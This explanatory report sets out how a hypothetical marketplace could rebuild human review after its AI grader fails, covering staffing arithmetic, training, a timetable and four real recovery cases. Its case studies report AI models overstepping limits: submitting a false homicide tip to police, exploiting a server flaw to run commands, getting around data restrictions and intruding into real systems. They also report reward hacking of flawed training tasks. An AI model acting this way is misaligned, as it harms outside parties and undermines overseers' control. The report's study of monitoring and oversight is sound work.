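At two minutes each, checking all 50,000 listings would take 1,667 hours a day. That would require about 278 people with six productive hours each. If days off, holidays and illness keep a third of the staff away on any given day, the marketplace would have to employ about 417 reviewers. It has 30, of whom about 20 are at work each day. They can check 3,600 listings a day, or about 7 percent of the total.

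The marketplace should therefore send them the listings where an error would do the most harm.

| Listings | Number a day | Bad ones among them | What the marketplace does at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines, child car seats and electrical goods | 3,000 | 90 | Has people check each one before publication |
| Other goods from new sellers | 7,000 | 140 | Holds them |
| Other goods from established sellers | 40,000 | 270 | Publishes them and removes bad ones when buyers complain |

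The first group takes 100 hours a day to check. If reviewers catch 60 percent of bad listings and wrongly flag 5 percent of good ones, they will flag about 200, of which 54 are bad. Experienced colleagues then need another 17 hours to recheck all 200 at five minutes each. That brings the total to 117 hours, just within the 120 that 20 people have. If reviewers checked 3,000 listings at random instead, they would catch only about 18 bad ones, many of them harmless by comparison.

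Accepting a false-alarm rate of 20 percent would catch more of the 90 bad listings, but rechecking would take 55 hours a day instead of 17. The marketplace should probably accept that rate only for the most dangerous products.

The held listings would soon pile up, so after a day or two the marketplace should stop accepting listings from new sellers and tell them when to try again.

The third group is the hardest to leave to the grader, because about 270 bad listings a day would go live. That may be tolerable if most of them are misdescribed phone cases and the marketplace refunds the buyers. If tests show that the grader has failed only on safety certificates, it can keep making the decisions for this group.

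### Stopping an activity instead of reviewing it

When reviewers are scarce, the safest response is sometimes to stop producing the work that needs review. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, the tests it runs on its own models.

One of the incidents behind this decision began with an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 invented and carried out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) confirms that on 18 July the model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its instructions prohibited logging in and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators, but police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's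 *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server or got around restrictions on data. The company judged that all of these incidents had minimal real-world impact but stopped anyway, which is a useful precedent for organizations tempted to wait for serious harm.

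Turning off internet access required no extra reviewers, and it also protects against kinds of misbehaviour that no reviewer would have known to look for. But Anthropic can't observe how its models behave on live websites in these tests. Similarly, if the marketplace stopped selling medicines for a month, it would lose those sales, and some sellers might not return.

Anthropic said the suspension would last until it had confirmed that its monitoring measures "reliably catch behaviors like these", so it was waiting for better monitoring, not a larger team of human reviewers. When an organization suspends an activity, it should write down its condition for restarting, preferably as a number. Otherwise people will argue about the standard later, when the suspension has become expensive. For example, the marketplace could require the grader to catch 160 of 200 newly adjudicated bad listings before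 it may decide anything again.

### Rechecking past decisions

The marketplace also has to find the mistakes the grader made before anyone noticed a problem. This can take far more work than handling new cases, and the first search may miss some of the mistakes.

Anthropic had this problem when it investigated whether Claude had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It first used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts, and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. The company found that set, which contained a fourth incident, in August while gathering files for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web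 addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. The company found no other incidents as serious as the first four.

People could not have read all 9.2 million transcripts. At two minutes each, 20 reviewers would need about seven years. But two AI models can miss the same problems, so people should read a random sample of the transcripts the model cleared.

Suppose the marketplace's grader has been failing for two months and has ruled on three million listings in that time. The marketplace should first find out when the grader began failing, perhaps by comparing audit results from before and after each change of model. It can then search for listings that share the known fault, such as a certificate made from the same forged template, and have people check those.

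For the rest, reviewers can check a random sample of 3,000 listings, which takes 20 people less than a day. If they find no errors, the error rate is probably below 0.1 percent, though that could still mean 3,000 bad listings. The reserve needs the same 120 hours a day to check new listings, so the marketplace may have to delay the search of old ones until more people arrive, or stop selling some risky products during the search.

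### Rebuilding the team

A more realistic goal than having people check all 50,000 listings again is to have them check the 10,000 a day that involve risky products or new sellers. Including rechecks, this would take about 64 people working each day, which requires 96 employees. The marketplace has 30, so it needs another 66.

An organization should start by calling its former reviewers. How many will return depends partly on how they left. *Meta wants to replace its human workers with AI* (Burleigh, 2025) reports that the payments company Klarna stopped hiring in late 2023 and let its workforce shrink from 4,500 to 3,500 as people left. People who leave this way have often found other jobs, and there is no list of laid-off staff who might welcome a call. Klarna's chatbot was meanwhile doing the work of 800 customer service agents, so if the company had suddenly withdrawn the chatbot, it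 would have needed extra labour equal to almost a quarter of its remaining workforce.

The marketplace can also borrow employees from other teams. In April 2026 Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and also reassigned some researchers. Each team had to meet strict criteria before its members could return to their old jobs, and most teams had met them by early summer. Without such criteria, managers may ask for their people back as soon as the crisis passes.

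The marketplace should rehire former reviewers first because they can help train everyone else. Suppose ten return and the marketplace hires 56 newcomers, of whom about 37 are at work on any day. If each group of three newcomers gets two hours of help a day from an experienced reviewer, training takes about 25 hours a day. The existing reserve can't spare that time, since checking the risky listings already takes 117 of its 120 hours. The ten returning reviewers add about 40 hours a day, which is enough.

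#### A reference set without the grader's labels

Newcomers need examples with correct answers, but most of the marketplace's recent records contain only the grader's verdicts. Newcomers who learn from those verdicts will also learn to overlook what the grader overlooked. Two people should therefore judge each example without seeing the grader's verdict, and a third should settle any disagreement. The record should state who supplied each answer, so that nobody later mistakes a model's label for a person's.

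The emergency work supplies much of the material for the test. Reviewers find about 54 bad listings a day among the risky products, so they would have 200 in four days. But they miss another 36 a day, which are probably harder to spot, so a test built only from the caught ones would overstate everyone's accuracy. The marketplace should add planted forgeries and bad listings found later, for instance through complaints.

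#### Training on disputed cases

Newcomers can start with clear examples and move on quickly to disputed ones. They might judge 50 disputed listings alone, write down their reasons, and then compare their decisions and reasons with those of experienced reviewers. At ten minutes per listing, this takes a little over eight hours.

Practice on prepared cases can work well. Gan and Gan cite medical research in which simulations combined with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. They add that an organization still has to check, for each task, whether its exercises cover the range of cases people meet in ordinary work. Newcomers should take a test on listings they haven't seen, because attending the course is not evidence of skill.

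#### From shadow review to authority

Newcomers should then judge real listings that experienced reviewers are deciding, without seeing their colleagues' verdicts. The risky products suit this best because 3 percent of them are bad. A newcomer who judges 180 a day would see about 108 bad listings in 20 working days, and experienced colleagues would catch about 65 of them. Adding 35 planted errors would give the marketplace about 100 known bad listings for scoring each newcomer. Several newcomers can judge the same listing because the experienced reviewer makes the actual decision.

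Those who pass should first decide on ordinary goods from new sellers, where mistakes do less harm. An experienced colleague should recheck a share of their approvals, much as US reactor operators who have lost their active status must work under supervision before regaining it. Newcomers can take on medicines and car seats once they have been accurate on real decisions.

### A rough timetable

The table assumes that people can learn the work in a few weeks. It is an estimate for a hypothetical company, and nobody has tested it.

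| Period | What happens | What would lengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | The duty manager restricts the grader | Nobody on duty has the authority |
| Days 1 to 3 | The reserve moves to risky listings | Customer service refuses to release people |
| Weeks 1 to 3 | Former reviewers return and help to build the reference set | They have new jobs, or the company has lost touch with them |
| Weeks 3 to 8 | The marketplace hires and trains newcomers | Important rules exist only in the memory of people who have left |
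| Weeks 8 to 12 | Newcomers judge listings in shadow | Many fail, or few experienced people can supervise them |
| Weeks 12 to 14 | Newcomers get authority, one kind of listing at a time | Rechecks find serious mistakes |

By the end of week 14, about 3.9 million ordinary listings from established sellers will have gone through without a human check. The marketplace therefore needs to repair or replace its grader while it rebuilds the team. Anthropic split its work in a similar way after the cybersecurity incidents. It paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks, then resumed most training with a new automated monitor. Some high-risk tasks stayed paused until people could review them.

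For work that takes years to learn, such as translation, only the steps that rely on former staff could happen this quickly.

### Four recoveries compared

Few organizations have published much about taking work back from a machine. The four cases below differ widely, and only two involved checking other people's material.

| | What the organization still had | Time to recover | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
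| Commonwealth Bank, 2025 | The employees whose jobs it had planned to cut | Three to four weeks | Staffing |
| Anthropic's training tasks, 2026 | The people who had built the tasks | About a month | Control over a backlog, with some errors of judgment |
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Trained reviewers, still employed | Up to six months | Part of the staffing, with no published test of judgment |
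| AccComp, from 2015 | Old records and paid help from the vendor | About two years | Judgment, according to interviews |

Commonwealth Bank of Australia had the easiest recovery because it reversed its decision so early. In July 2025 it told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs, 45 of them because of a new AI voice bot on its customer inquiries line (American Banker, *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*). By 21 August it had decided to keep the 45 roles. The bank admitted that its first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" (Crozier, 2025, *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*), and confirmed to Information Age that it had been wrong to consider the jobs unnecessary.

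The bank had believed that the bot was reducing calls. The union's press release, *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*, states that calls were rising and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union was fighting the cuts, so its account isn't neutral, but these signs are sensible for any company to watch for after automating work. If staff need overtime to keep up, the machine is probably doing less than managers think.

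The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs* reports that the affected employees could stay, move to another job at the bank or leave. They had been doing the work until a few weeks earlier, so the bank had no lost skill to restore. The case is good evidence that a company can reverse a decision quickly before people leave, but not of how well they would have worked after a year away. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found that accountants at AccComp, who had relied on software for years, had to relearn complex manual work.

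Anthropic's case is closer to what a failing grader would require, because human review had fallen behind. The company trains its models partly on automatically scored practice tasks. If a task is flawed, the model can learn to cheat for a high score. Automated monitors looked for these flaws, and people had to decide what to do about each flagged task. By spring 2026, teams were producing tasks faster than the company could vet them, and flaws were accumulating faster than it could filter or fix them.

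In April Anthropic froze all changes to these tasks for roughly a month. The people who had built the tasks tested and repaired them while other teams rebuilt the review process. The company flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks in use, and models could train on a flagged task again only after it had been repaired and had passed a new certification. The freeze gave reviewers time to catch up because nothing new was arriving. The marketplace could stop new arrivals only by closing to sellers.

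Even so, some human reviewers dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, and flawed tasks stayed in use too long. Anthropic suspects that the remaining flaws may have contributed to its cybersecurity incidents that summer. It responded by tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. The marketplace could also require a second person to approve each dismissal and have someone recheck a random sample every week.
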